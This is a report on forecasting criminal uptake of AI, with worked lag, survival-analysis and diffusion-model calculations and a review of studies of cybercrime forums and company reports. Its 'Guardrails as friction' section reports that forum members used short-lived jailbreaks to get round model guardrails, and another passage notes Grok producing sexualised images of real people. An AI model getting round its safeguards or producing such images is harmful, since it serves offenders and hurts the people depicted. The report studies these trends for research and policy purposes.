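Rapid improvement is a reason to split past lags into their parts, start a new count for each new ability, and give a wider range. The method would fail only if AI also shortened the second kind of wait. That could happen if, for example, agents became good at finding ways to launder money, and it would leave visible evidence. In the fastest dated case, a crime for money took about five years to become routine. If offenders made several different AI-enabled crimes routine within a year or two of the ability becoming cheap, a forecaster should stop relying on the old lags.

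## Calculating the timing, growth and ceiling of uptake

A forecaster can use comparison cases to calculate when uptake is likely to begin, how fast it might grow and where it might stop. The arithmetic is simple, but each step involves a choice that can change the answer by years. For example, a forecaster might ask when offenders will repeatedly extort money with malicious software that an AI model wrote for them. This question specifies an ability (writing working software), an offence (extortion) and a stage of uptake (repeated use). One obvious date to start counting from is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot that could write short programs.

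### Sorting the lags by stage

The earlier cases give these lags. Several are upper limits or rough figures.

| Stage | Finished waits | Unfinished or loosely dated waits |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded use | Free-call hacking, 10 years | |
| Repeated use | Phishing, 8 months; drug sales for bitcoin, 25 months; ransomware paid in bitcoin, 56 months; phone cloning, 7 years; printed guns, 8 years | Laundering drug cash through cryptocurrency, 5 to 16 years; pocket skimming, over 12 years |
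| Sale as a product or service | Zeus, none; rented botnets, 5 years; phishing kits, 10 years; cloned phones, 12 years; booters, 13 years; printed guns, 13 years | |
| Routine use | Advance-fee fraud by email, 5 years; automatic calling, 8 years; phone cloning, 12 years; phishing, 12 years; telemarketing fraud, 20 years | Pocket skimming, over 12 years; printed guns, over 13 years |

Among waits that have ended, the median is 56 months for repeated use, 11 years for sale and 12 years for routine use. Only the repeated-use row is relevant to the example.

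The two Bitcoin lags in that row have the firmest dates, so they feature heavily below. Silk Road's opening fits the definition of repeated use fairly well because many unconnected sellers soon joined, but CryptoLocker fits less well because it was a single operation. Neither case is especially similar to software that writes other software.

### A range from a few cases

Counting 25 months from November 2022 gives December 2024, and counting 56 months gives July 2027. The new lag could easily be shorter than 25 months or longer than 56, so these dates are not a reliable forecast range.

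Suppose a forecaster has *n* past lags and no reason to think the new one will be longer or shorter than any of them. Statisticians call such lags exchangeable, meaning that every ranking of the *n* + 1 lags is equally likely. The new lag therefore has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the longest. More generally, the past lags divide the timeline into *n* + 1 gaps, and the new lag has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of falling into each (Loots and Coolen, 2026, *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data*).

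With only the two Bitcoin lags, there are three gaps. The chance of uptake between December 2024 and July 2027 is one in three, with the same chance that it comes earlier and the same chance that it comes later. Using all five finished waits for repeated use gives six gaps:

| Lag | Date, counting from November 2022 | Chance of uptake by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | July 2023 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 25 months | December 2024 | 2/6 (33%) |
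| 56 months | July 2027 | 3/6 (50%) |
| 84 months | November 2029 | 4/6 (67%) |
| 96 months | November 2030 | 5/6 (83%) |

The range from the shortest lag to the longest now spans more than seven years, yet it has only a two-in-three chance of containing the actual lag. In general, the chance is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so a forecaster who wants a 90% range needs 19 well-dated past cases, and very few crime researchers have that many on any subject.

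The method uses only the order of the lags, so it doesn't need bell-shaped data, but it can't estimate how far beyond 96 months a longer wait might run. It also depends entirely on exchangeability, which is doubtful here. The two Bitcoin cases share a technology and a starting date, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles AI. Anyone confident that offenders will adopt AI faster than they adopted printed guns has already rejected exchangeability. They can still use the table, but should say which way they are adjusting it and by how much.

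### Counting technologies that nobody adopted

The calculation so far leaves out pocket skimming, whose wait for repeated use was still unfinished after more than 12 years.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient leaves a study alive. They know that the patient survived for, say, three years, but not what happened next. The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier method, which D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, set out for clinicians. An unfinished case counts among those still waiting until its record ends, and then drops out of the count without registering as an event. Each time an event does occur,

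new share still waiting = old share × (1 − events ÷ cases still waiting just before).

The table below applies this to the five finished waits, to pocket skimming and to two invented technologies, A and B. These two stand for the neglected technologies that a proper search would find. A's record ends after three years and B's after six, both without repeated criminal use.

| Month | What happened | Cases waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
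|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Phishing | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 25 | Drug sales for bitcoin | 7 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 36 | Record of technology A ends | 6 | 75% |
| 56 | Ransomware paid in bitcoin | 5 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 72 | Record of technology B ends | 4 | 60% |
| 84 | Phone cloning | 3 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 96 | Printed guns | 2 | 40% × 1/2 = 20% |
| 144 | Record of pocket skimming ends | 1 | 20% |

The chance of uptake by July 2027 is now 40%. Counting only the finished waits, three of the five had ended by 56 months, which would suggest 60%. The median wait rises from 56 months to 84, which moves the median forecast date from July 2027 to November 2029. Adding two made-up technologies and one real one has delayed that date by more than two years, so it is worth spending time searching for neglected cases.

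Treating the three unfinished cases as permanent failures would instead underestimate uptake. It would put uptake by eight years at five out of eight, or 63%. Kaplan-Meier gives 80% because it allows for the possibility that offenders took up technologies A and B soon after the records for those technologies ended.

The table also makes it easy to update the forecast. If December 2024 passes without uptake, the chance of no uptake by July 2027 becomes 60% ÷ 75%, or 80%, so the chance of uptake by then falls from 40% to 20%.

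D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and crime data strain all of them:

- Cases whose records end early should have the same prospects as cases that researchers keep following. This fails if researchers stop watching a technology because offenders plainly have no use for it.
- Cases that enter early and late should have the same chances, which fails if offenders now adopt technologies faster than they used to.
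- The dates should be exact. The lag for phone cloning is really "at most seven years", and the lag for laundering drug cash is so loose that the table omits it.

Loots and Coolen designed their method partly for imprecise dates like these. For simple unfinished waits, it splits the probability attached to each one into equal shares for that case, each case still waiting, and the unknown. This gives lower and upper bounds around the Kaplan-Meier figure. For the eight cases above, the chance of waiting more than five years is between 52% and 65%, against 60% from Kaplan-Meier, and the chance of waiting more than nine years is between 16% and 32%, against 20%. These bounds understate the real uncertainty because they assume that AI is exchangeable with the other cases.

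### How fast uptake grows

The date when repeated use begins does not determine how many offenders will follow. The simplest model of growth is the logistic curve, a formula for the S-shape that Rogers described:

uptake at time *t* = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate, *t*₀ is the time when uptake reaches half the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. While uptake is far below the ceiling, growth is almost exactly exponential.

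The logistic curve has no account of why anyone adopts first. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, supplied one in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested a model on eleven household products. Bass assumed that some buyers decide independently and others copy previous buyers:

hazard = *p* + *qF*(*t*)

The hazard is the chance that an eventual adopter who hasn't yet adopted does so in the coming period. *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, measures adoption that doesn't depend on other people, as when a gang reads about a coding tool in the news and tries it. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly people copy each other, as when a gang tries the tool after hearing of a rival's success.

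Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, a teaching note, give a version for yearly calculations:

new adopters = (*p* + *q* × adopters so far ÷ ceiling) × (ceiling − adopters so far)

Suppose that 1,000 extortion gangs will eventually use AI-written software, and that *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38. The number of gangs is invented, but the two coefficients are close to typical values for consumer products. In the first year, 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 gangs adopt. In the second year, the hazard rises to 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414, and 970 gangs remain, so about 40 more adopt. The number adopting each year rises until the eighth year, when it reaches about 110, and then falls as fewer gangs remain.

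### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Now suppose that the ceiling is 5,000 gangs, *p* is 0.006 and *q* is 0.32. These figures are also invented. The running totals are as follows.

| End of year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 69 |
| 3 | 123 | 121 |
| 4 | 190 | 188 |
| 5 | 273 | 275 |
| 8 | 588 | 705 |
| 12 | 906 | 1,861 |

The two totals stay within 2% of each other for five years, although one ceiling is five times the other. No crime data are accurate enough to detect a difference that small. Estimates of American mobile phone fraud in 1998, for instance, differed by a factor of three.

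*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is a general problem with S-curves. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about what will eventually slow growth. Some families of curves are identical until they approach their ceilings, so even perfect early data could not distinguish between them. Rogers's categories suggest a practical reason too. The first figures cover only innovators and early adopters, so they are no guide to later adopters if those adopters behave differently.

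The errors also tend to make growth seem closer to its end than it is. Sandberg and colleagues note that forecasters who fit S-curves usually place the turning point close to the present, as people have repeatedly done when predicting that world oil production was about to peak. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found a similar pattern with the Bass model, whose fitted ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. In simulations under realistic conditions, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the coefficient of imitation 30% too high. A forecaster who fits a curve to a few years of data on AI-enabled crime will therefore tend to conclude that it is about to level off.

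Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling from outside the sales data, for example from a survey of buyers, and using the data only for *p* and *q*. Forecasters can't survey extortionists about their purchasing plans, but they can use the crime script to estimate how many gangs each step could support, then take the smallest number as the ceiling. If 250 launderers are willing to handle ransoms and each can serve four gangs, the ceiling is 1,000 gangs, even if the software improves. If AI agents took over the laundering, the limit might become the supply of victims who will pay, which might support 5,000 gangs. (These numbers are also illustrative.) Choosing between the two columns then means deciding whether AI will remove the laundering bottleneck, which investigators can look into.

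The Bass model also counts only first use and ignores people who give up, so it cannot represent the end of a crime harvest such as phone cloning. In its basic form, everyone can meet everyone else and imitation only encourages adoption, whereas real offenders hide what works and warn each other about tools that don't. Lilien and colleagues add that most past adoption curves come from products that succeeded, which biases forecasts upward. The growth table therefore applies only if repeated use begins, and the forecaster should report the table alongside the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance that repeated use will begin.

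### Adjusting for faster diffusion

Some of the lags in the example date from the 1980s and 1990s, and people may adopt technology faster now. The best-known evidence is in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. The paper infers when each country adopted a technology from the shape of the growth in the technology's use there. Its estimates were precise and plausible for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs with enough data. The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average.

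The 47-year figure is no use for forecasting crime, because Comin and Hobijn count from invention and measure whole countries. The trend towards shorter lags might be useful, but not if a forecaster simply subtracts years. ChatGPT appeared almost 14 years after Bitcoin, so the trend would shorten the lag by about six years. Subtracting six years from a lag of 25 months would date offenders' adoption of ChatGPT to nearly four years before its release. Comin and Hobijn also point out that the trend cannot go on forever.

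A percentage avoids this absurdity. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Lags shrank by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which gives

adjusted lag = old lag × e^(−0.0111 × years between the two technologies).

For Bitcoin and ChatGPT the multiplier is 0.86, so a lag of 25 months becomes 21 and a lag of 56 months becomes 48. Lags in older cases shrink more. For example, the seven-year lag for phone cloning, which started in 1983, falls to about four and a half years.

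Fink and colleagues also report a much steeper decline of 5.7% a year for technologies invented after 1990, which would cut the two Bitcoin lags to 11 and 25 months. This figure is a weak basis for predicting how offenders will behave, because it comes from only three technologies (2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks) and the data count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

There are two reasons to doubt even the gentler adjustment. Fink and colleagues date mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all to 1973, yet the average lag was 14 years for phones and computers and 37 for electric cars. A technology's date is evidently a poor guide to any single case. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, which covers 31 electrical household products in the United States, found that the time to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling fell from 13.8 years to 6.9 between 1946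 and 1980. But the trend disappeared once the analysis accounted for rising incomes, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale. If households sped up because they had more money, extortionists wouldn't necessarily speed up too.

The criminal cases show no acceleration. Of the five cases in which offenders came to use a technology repeatedly, the newest technology, printed guns, took the longest to reach that point. Five cases are far too few to establish a trend or rule one out. A sensible compromise is to publish the forecast both with no adjustment and with the 1.1% adjustment, and to treat 5.7% as an extreme case.

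### When the clock starts

AI tools did not all become cheaply available at once, so the adoption lag has several possible starting dates. ChatGPT could write a short program in 2022, but the user generally had to copy it out, run it and report the errors. Coding agents can edit files, run the code and fix the errors themselves. They are arguably the first tools that do most of the work of writing the software an extortionist needs.

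Coding agents also lack a single release date. *November Inflection* (2026), a post by a veteran programmer, puts the turning point in November 2025, when new models made many harder coding problems solvable. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* splits its analysis at January 2026 for a similar reason. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) describes engineers who stopped writing code by hand around the release of two more models in February 2026. A survey by JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, found that 90% of professional developers were using coding agents at work at least weekly by the middle of the year.

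These months are at most three months apart, so the choice among them hardly matters. Counting from coding agents instead of ChatGPT moves every date by about three years. The table uses January 2026 for the agents and also includes a later start for Bitcoin, July 2010, when the first large exchange opened.

| Lags used | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Coding agents, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 56 months, unadjusted | December 2024 and July 2027 | February 2028 and September 2030 |
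| Shortened by 1.1% a year | August 2024 and November 2026 | October 2027 and November 2029 |
| Shortened by 5.7% a year | October 2023 and December 2024 | October 2026 and October 2027 |
| 7 and 38 months, with Bitcoin counted from July 2010 | June 2023 and January 2026 | August 2026 and March 2029 |

The same two historical cases can thus produce any date from June 2023 to September 2030, so someone who wanted to defend a particular date could find a plausible-looking combination of assumptions to support it. The starting date has the largest effect overall, though the steep adjustment almost cancels it out.

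In the example, the better starting date depends on how well the offenders can program. The release of ChatGPT is a reasonable start for experienced programmers who want help with parts of their software. The arrival of coding agents is a better start for people who could not otherwise have produced the software at all. The date should not depend on offenders' enthusiasm for a tool, because counting from when they begin to use it would remove the lag that the forecaster is trying to measure.

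A later starting date can also become an excuse for a failed forecast. When a predicted date passes without uptake, the forecaster can say that the technology wasn't good enough until last year and restart the count. Since AI keeps improving, this could go on indefinitely. To prevent this, forecasters can publish the starting date with the forecast and treat any new starting date as a new forecast, while the old one stays on the record and is still scored.

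### Writing a forecast that can be scored

"AI will soon transform extortion" can never be wrong. A version that somebody could score might read:

> There is an estimated 40% probability that, by 31 July 2027, at least three unconnected offenders or gangs will each have extorted money from two or more victims using malicious software that an AI model mostly wrote.

The forecaster should attach several details:

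- **Clock and cases:** November 2022, with the eight waits in the Kaplan-Meier table and no adjustment for faster diffusion.
- **Evidence:** court records, police statements, or incident reports that explain how investigators identified the AI's part in the software.
- **Deadline for evidence:** 31 January 2028, because crimes often come to light months later.
- **Judges:** two people who did not write the forecast. If they disagree, the result is "unresolved".

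The thresholds of three gangs and two victims are arbitrary, but they prevent a single hobbyist from settling the question. The word "mostly" will probably be the hardest part to judge, because investigators often see only the finished program, and one written by an AI model may look much like one written by a person. A forecaster could replace "mostly" with a test that is easier to verify, such as whether chat logs show the offender asking for the main components.

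The forecaster should also publish the probabilities for earlier and later dates from the Kaplan-Meier table: 25% by December 2024, 60% by November 2029 and 80% by November 2030. Readers can then see before 2030 whether the forecast is going badly. A separate growth forecast should include its ceiling and the bottleneck that sets it.

If the clock starts in January 2026, the same table gives only a 13% chance of uptake by July 2027. The Brier score, a common way to compare such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If uptake comes in time, the 40% forecast scores 0.36 and the 13% forecast scores 0.77. If it doesn't, they score 0.16 and about 0.02. A single result would not prove that either starting date was right, since an event with a 13% chance happens about one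 time in eight. Forecasters would need to apply both clocks to many offences and compare the average scores.

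## Checking the forecast against what offenders say about AI

It may take until January 2028 to score the extortion forecast, but offenders have been writing about AI on their forums since ChatGPT appeared. A forum post is weaker evidence than a court case, because people often discuss a tool before deciding whether to use it. Still, earlier offenders advertised phishing kits and booters online, so similar advertisements should appear for useful AI tools.

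### Three studies of the forums

The largest study is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas. Collier and Thomas also worked on the study of booter operators. The team searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Two coders read and classified 3,203 of these threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn at random from within topics that software had identified, and 2,603 that an AI model picked because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. One coder also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

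The sampling method greatly affected the results. About a fifth of the threads the model selected had nothing to do with AI, and the rest were so heavily about vibe coding that they would have been wholly misleading on their own. Other uses were far more common in the random samples. The total of 97,895 threads is also much larger than the number that were about AI, because the search terms included "model" and one passing mention was enough to include a thread.

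Dupont and colleagues worked with fewer threads but included some from forums that vet their members. They used a security company's search tool to find discussions of malicious AI use from January to July 2025. It returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out threads about AI-generated pornography and about AI that supposedly makes cryptocurrency trading profitable, so readers can learn little from their results about these two popular subjects.

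The third study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), follows fraud from preparation to payout. The researchers collected 373,024 posts and comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on the Tor forum Dread and searched them for 32 AI-related terms.

### Two possible futures

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios, one for the most they expected AI to change cybercrime and one for the least. They named the first the Stand-Alone Complex, after a Japanese animated series. In this scenario, AI agents do most of a gang's work, and someone sells the whole operation as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person can run. People would still have to repair unreliable tools and respond to the police, and rival owners would compete for the same customers and hijacked computers.

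The lower scenario has a deliberately silly name, "vibercrime". In it, coding assistants let one programmer maintain more projects. They also bring in some newcomers, who sell shoddy products they don't understand. The business of cybercrime otherwise stays much the same.

Their findings were closer to the vibercrime scenario, but even that assumed AI would make it easier for unskilled people to start. They saw little sign of this up to the end of 2025.

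### Fraud and spam came first

Most of the practical use of AI was in schemes that earn very little per page or message. People filled websites with generated articles to collect advertising money, wrote e-books, ran fake social media accounts and promoted dubious cryptocurrencies. They had automated much of this work before ChatGPT because it was profitable only in bulk. AI also helped them vary their text and behaviour so that platforms would not detect their bots.

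Even so, the schemes took a lot of labour and often earned only a few hundred dollars a week. People copied text between programs, edited it to sound human and released it slowly to avoid bans. Romance fraudsters used AI in similar ways. One person who sold intimate content under a false identity reported sending messages in a cloned voice and making live deepfake video calls to the few customers who insisted. Another forum member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a much-discussed AI "influencer", 4,995 would fail.

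Dupont and colleagues also found more inventive ideas for fraud than for malicious software. Forum members discussed rehearsing a deceptive call with a chatbot, feeding persuasive lines to call-centre staff in real time, and having an AI agent negotiate with ransomware victims. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont predicts that fraudsters will profit from AI sooner than malware writers will, partly because organisations have AI defences that most individuals lack. He calls this assessment very uncertain, but it fits the history. Earlier tools left persuasion to people, and software that can hold a conversation could take it over.

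AI had not visibly taken over the other work that earlier tools left to people. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that set up servers, run booters, manage botnets or cash out the proceeds. The booter operators who found such work boring would presumably have paid for these services.

### Who gains, by skill

The forums suggest that chatbots help with coding more when the user can already program. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code and error messages. Novices often couldn't tell which part of a generated program had failed, or what to ask the chatbot to fix.

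Novices can also already get free scripts from forums or rent an attack from a booter, so an AI model that writes a mediocre attack program helps them little. Hughes and colleagues add that many newcomers want the company and status of a hacking community as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot can't give them that company or status.

The offenders who experiment most with AI do not necessarily benefit from it. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, published by the security company Sophos in November 2023, reviewed four forums. Members of the two more professional forums mostly discussed what AI might do later. Members of the two less skilled forums were already trying to generate malware with it, but none of the results looked new or sophisticated. A forecaster who counted attempts would have wrongly concluded that novices were ahead.

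Dupont and colleagues rated 40% of the 2025 conversations as showing low technical skill, 28% as medium and 32% as high. These ratings are subjective and apply to whole threads, so they indicate roughly who was talking about AI but don't measure who gained from it. Forum posts may also understate what novices achieve, because someone whose AI-written program works has less reason to ask for help than someone whose program doesn't. Hughes and colleagues also caution that people are bad at judging their own productivity.

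### Criminal chatbots and ordinary ones

WormGPT, which its developers advertised as a chatbot for criminals, went on sale in June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's release. Its developers closed it that August, blaming press attention and admitting that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Sophos counted ten such products in its 2023 review. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found only three new ones, and one of those had a download link that didn't work.

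Buyers were not impressed by criminal AI products. In the threads that Hughes and colleagues read, people mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the tools might do, and interest declined from early 2024. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal products across 50 threads, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced members often dismissed the products as mainstream models with a new name and a higher price.

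Offenders talked more about general-purpose models than about criminal ones. ChatGPT appeared in 32 of the 61 threads that discussed lawful products. On Dread, general-purpose models accounted for 968 matches, compared with 109 for criminal models.

Group-IB, another security company, takes the criminal products more seriously. It identified at least three active sellers, with subscriptions of $30 to $200 a month and more than 1,000 customers in total. A thousand customers would bring in between $30,000 and $200,000 a month. A product with low sales can still matter, since the people who infected computers for paying customers also earned little and still made other crimes possible. But those people sold something no lawful company offered, while a criminal chatbot has to compete with ordinary ones that are often better and cheaper.

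### Guardrails as friction

Guardrails made AI less dependable, though they did not stop determined users. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had some early success with "jailbreaks" (ways to get round a model's guardrails). After late 2024, members complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. This is a bigger problem for someone running a business, who needs a method that will still work next month, than for someone who wants a single answer, for whom one success may be enough.

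Many users turned to downloadable models, which a company can't correct once they've been downloaded. These models were slower, less capable and needed expensive hardware. The same trade-off appears in the conversations that Dupont and colleagues read. Users also worried that criminal chatbots might contain hidden code that steals from customers, and that AI companies keep their chats and cooperate with the police. Monitoring may therefore deter some people whom a model's refusal would not.

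Prices offer another way to judge guardrails. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of fake nude images of real people, which should rise when the images become harder to make. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for an image of a real woman, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues contrast this trade with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early 2026 users could make sexualised images of real people with Grok without specialist help, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban the platform. Grok also had a huge audience on X, so guardrails alone can't explain the difference in scale between the two cases.

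The evidence for friction comes mainly from complaints. These may also arise because people keep good jailbreaks to themselves, since a company can easily find and block a published one. Guardrails also matter little for the most common uses. Experienced programmers wanted help with ordinary code, which guardrails aren't meant to block.

### Saturation

People who used AI to produce more spam found that everyone else was doing the same. They also lost visitors as people began asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of clicking through to websites. Their income per page fell, so they made more pages, which made the glut worse.

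Romance fraudsters reported similar difficulties. They believed that some potential victims now talked to AI companions and that others had grown suspicious of anyone they met online. Some fraudsters responded by having fewer, more personal conversations and charging more. These are the fraudsters' opinions, with no financial records to support them. If they are right, the ceiling on a crime can fall as more offenders adopt the tool, and the growth curves calculated earlier would overestimate uptake because they assume a fixed ceiling.

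A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret. Talk of AI-written articles, for example, peaked early and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues suspect it fell because people shared methods until they worked and then had less to discuss. It might equally have fallen because many gave up as their income dropped.

### What changed in January 2026

The team later extended its data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The main change was that offenders began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for vibe coding on a large scale. Lawful businesses did so at about the same time, so the adoption lag for ordinary programming was close to zero. Offenders didn't have to build a new product or trust a new supplier, and most of their requests looked innocent.

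Users reported falling prices for software work, and they often announced that they had finished a program, then complained that it made no money. Some people supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs. Novices still struggled, and experienced users increasingly complained that AI-written code was hard to maintain. AI agents mostly handled dull administration and ran fake accounts, often through racks of mobile phones that make bots look like separate people.

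Sophos' *AI in the underground*, published in June 2026, also reports a rise since the start of January in offers to hire or team up with people who could put AI to work, along with advertisements for realistic voice bots. Its researchers did not test the sellers' claims. In *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, Palmer (2026) highlights malware writers' fear that AI will take their work, which suggests that at least some of them believe it is useful.

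The new evidence is thinner than it looks from the total of 175,290, because the researchers read only 575 threads for the update. An AI model had picked out 548 of them by the same method that over-represented vibe coding in the first sample, which could exaggerate how common vibe coding had become. However, a separate count of product names supports the timing, because mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026.

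By mid-2026 Hughes and colleagues still saw no evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. On the extortion forecast, their update shows that offenders had coding assistants by early 2026, but not that three gangs had used them to write extortion software.

### How close AI has come to the money

The Dread study shows at which steps of a fraud people discuss AI. The nine communities cover six steps, some with two communities each, and the last two steps involve the money most directly.

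| Step | AI mentions | Share of posts and comments | Monthly mentions before ChatGPT | Monthly mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 682 | 1.04% | 0.2 | 19.1 |
| Stolen data | 96 | 0.09% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| False identities | 30 | 0.18% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Laundering | 5 | 0.04% | 0 | 0.1 |

Overall, mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month after it, a twentyfold increase. Sundriyal and colleagues give the later period as 35 months, but collection ended in January 2026, about 38 months after the release. Dividing by 38 gives 26.8 mentions a month, which is still a nineteenfold increase.

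The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the community about attacking banks and 27 months after it in the laundering community. These delays are weak evidence of adoption lags because they rest on only three mentions in the first community and five in the second. If three mentions fell at random over 38 months, the first would come in month 18 or later about 15% of the time. For five mentions and month 27, the chance is only about 0.2%. But that calculation assumes the mentions are independent, and all five were comments, so several may come from one conversation.

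The low totals are more informative than the dates. The two communities produced about 17,700 posts and comments, which mentioned AI eight times. If they had mentioned it as often as the fraud-technique communities did, there would have been about 30 mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects a real ceiling, a delay, or operators' reluctance to discuss their work. Reluctance seems a poor explanation for laundering at least, because posts in the laundering community drew more replies than posts anywhere else in the study.

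That fits the older cases, in which collecting the money was often the bottleneck. Launderers may still have been using AI, since someone can ask a chatbot to draft a false invoice without mentioning it on Dread.

### Why two companies disagree

Sophos and Group-IB interpreted the forums very differently. In 2023, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the four forums it examined, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. A year later, one Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about AI models and more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Sophos concluded that many offenders still seemed to be waiting to see how the technology developed.

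Group-IB reports that forum posts containing AI keywords have risen by 371% since 2019, and says that AI is now "core infrastructure" for criminals. But 2019 was three years before ChatGPT, so almost any such count would have grown since then. Group-IB counted 23,621 opening posts and 298,231 replies in 2025, but replies had peaked at over 300,000 in 2023.

The two sources differ more in their conclusions than in their counts. Group-IB's figure works out at about 2,000 opening posts a month in 2025, while Hughes and colleagues found about 2,600 matching threads a month in the archive they searched, up to December 2025. The forums and keywords differ, but both sources found a steady and fairly modest flow of discussion. Group-IB treats this as a sign of industrial use, but Hughes and colleagues read thousands of the matching threads and found mostly curiosity, complaints and small-time moneymaking.

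Both companies sell protection against cybercrime, so they could gain from alarming their customers. Sophos's early reviews were sceptical despite that interest, which makes them somewhat more believable. Its view has since shifted, with Sophos (2026) saying, based partly on customers' incidents, that AI-assisted deception of victims has moved "from experimental to operational". The June 2026 review came from a different Sophos team and gave no comparable post counts, so it can't show how much discussion had grown.

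Sources differ even on when discussion of AI began. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, reports that the subject came up only sporadically before 2025 and now has dedicated threads on at least seven forums. Sophos had already found a Russian-language site with an AI section dating from 2019.

### What silence can tell us

One objection to all of these studies is that capable offenders don't explain their methods to strangers. They may use private channels or say nothing. Dupont and colleagues add that some forum members are undercover security analysts, so the people who do talk may not all be offenders.

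Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful tool would have become visible anyway, because someone would have sold it, adapted it or offered lessons in it. Zeus and the booters both left such traces. But past markets often formed slowly. In the six earlier cases where the lag between availability and sale can be dated, the median was 11 years. Only Zeus went on sale in less than three years and eight months, the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of this study. Some of those lags include years before criminal forums existed, so a market should form faster now.

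WormGPT strengthens the reply. Sellers tried to create a market within seven months but lacked satisfied customers. If criminal chatbots had turned novices into competent attackers, some of them would probably have said so, and sellers would certainly have quoted them.

The reply is weaker when an ordinary subscription is good enough, because then there is no special tool to sell. People do still resell access. Sophos saw stolen ChatGPT accounts on sale in 2023 and brokered access to several companies' models in 2026. Dupont and colleagues found a seller asking $80 for an account with a $250-a-month Google subscription. This trade shows that people on criminal forums want mainstream AI, but not what they use it for. Many of the success stories that Hughes and colleagues read were about day jobs and hobbies.

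The reply is weakest for organised groups that have their own staff and no wish to help competitors. Sophos noted that Chinese-language gangs running long investment scams were already often using AI for text and images, while the forums it reviewed showed only a slight shift. Hughes and colleagues likewise found little about deepfake fraud against companies, though defenders have reported it, and concluded that it was probably confined to more professional operations. Silence on the forums is therefore fairly good evidence that AI had not given large numbers of novices new abilities by mid-2026, but poor evidence about the gangs that may cause the largest losses.

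In comments to Help Net Security, Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products on sale whose sellers claim to use AI. This measure doesn't require offenders to describe their own crimes, and it should be easy to collect because sellers have little reason to hide a selling point. A steady rise could signal the end of the experimental phase. But false claims could also attract buyers, a problem Dupont partly acknowledges by warning that advertising isn't adoption. A researcher could check the claims by recording which products still have paying customers six months later.

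## Checking the forecast against attacks, losses and company reports

Victims, police forces and security companies have also tried to count AI-enabled crime. Their figures don't rely on what offenders choose to post, but they vary with the definition of "AI-enabled", and published estimates of the AI-enabled share range from about 2% to 84%.

### The headline shares

The highest figure comes from an October 2026 CBS News story, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Its source is the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), for which the security company Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security staff. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026).

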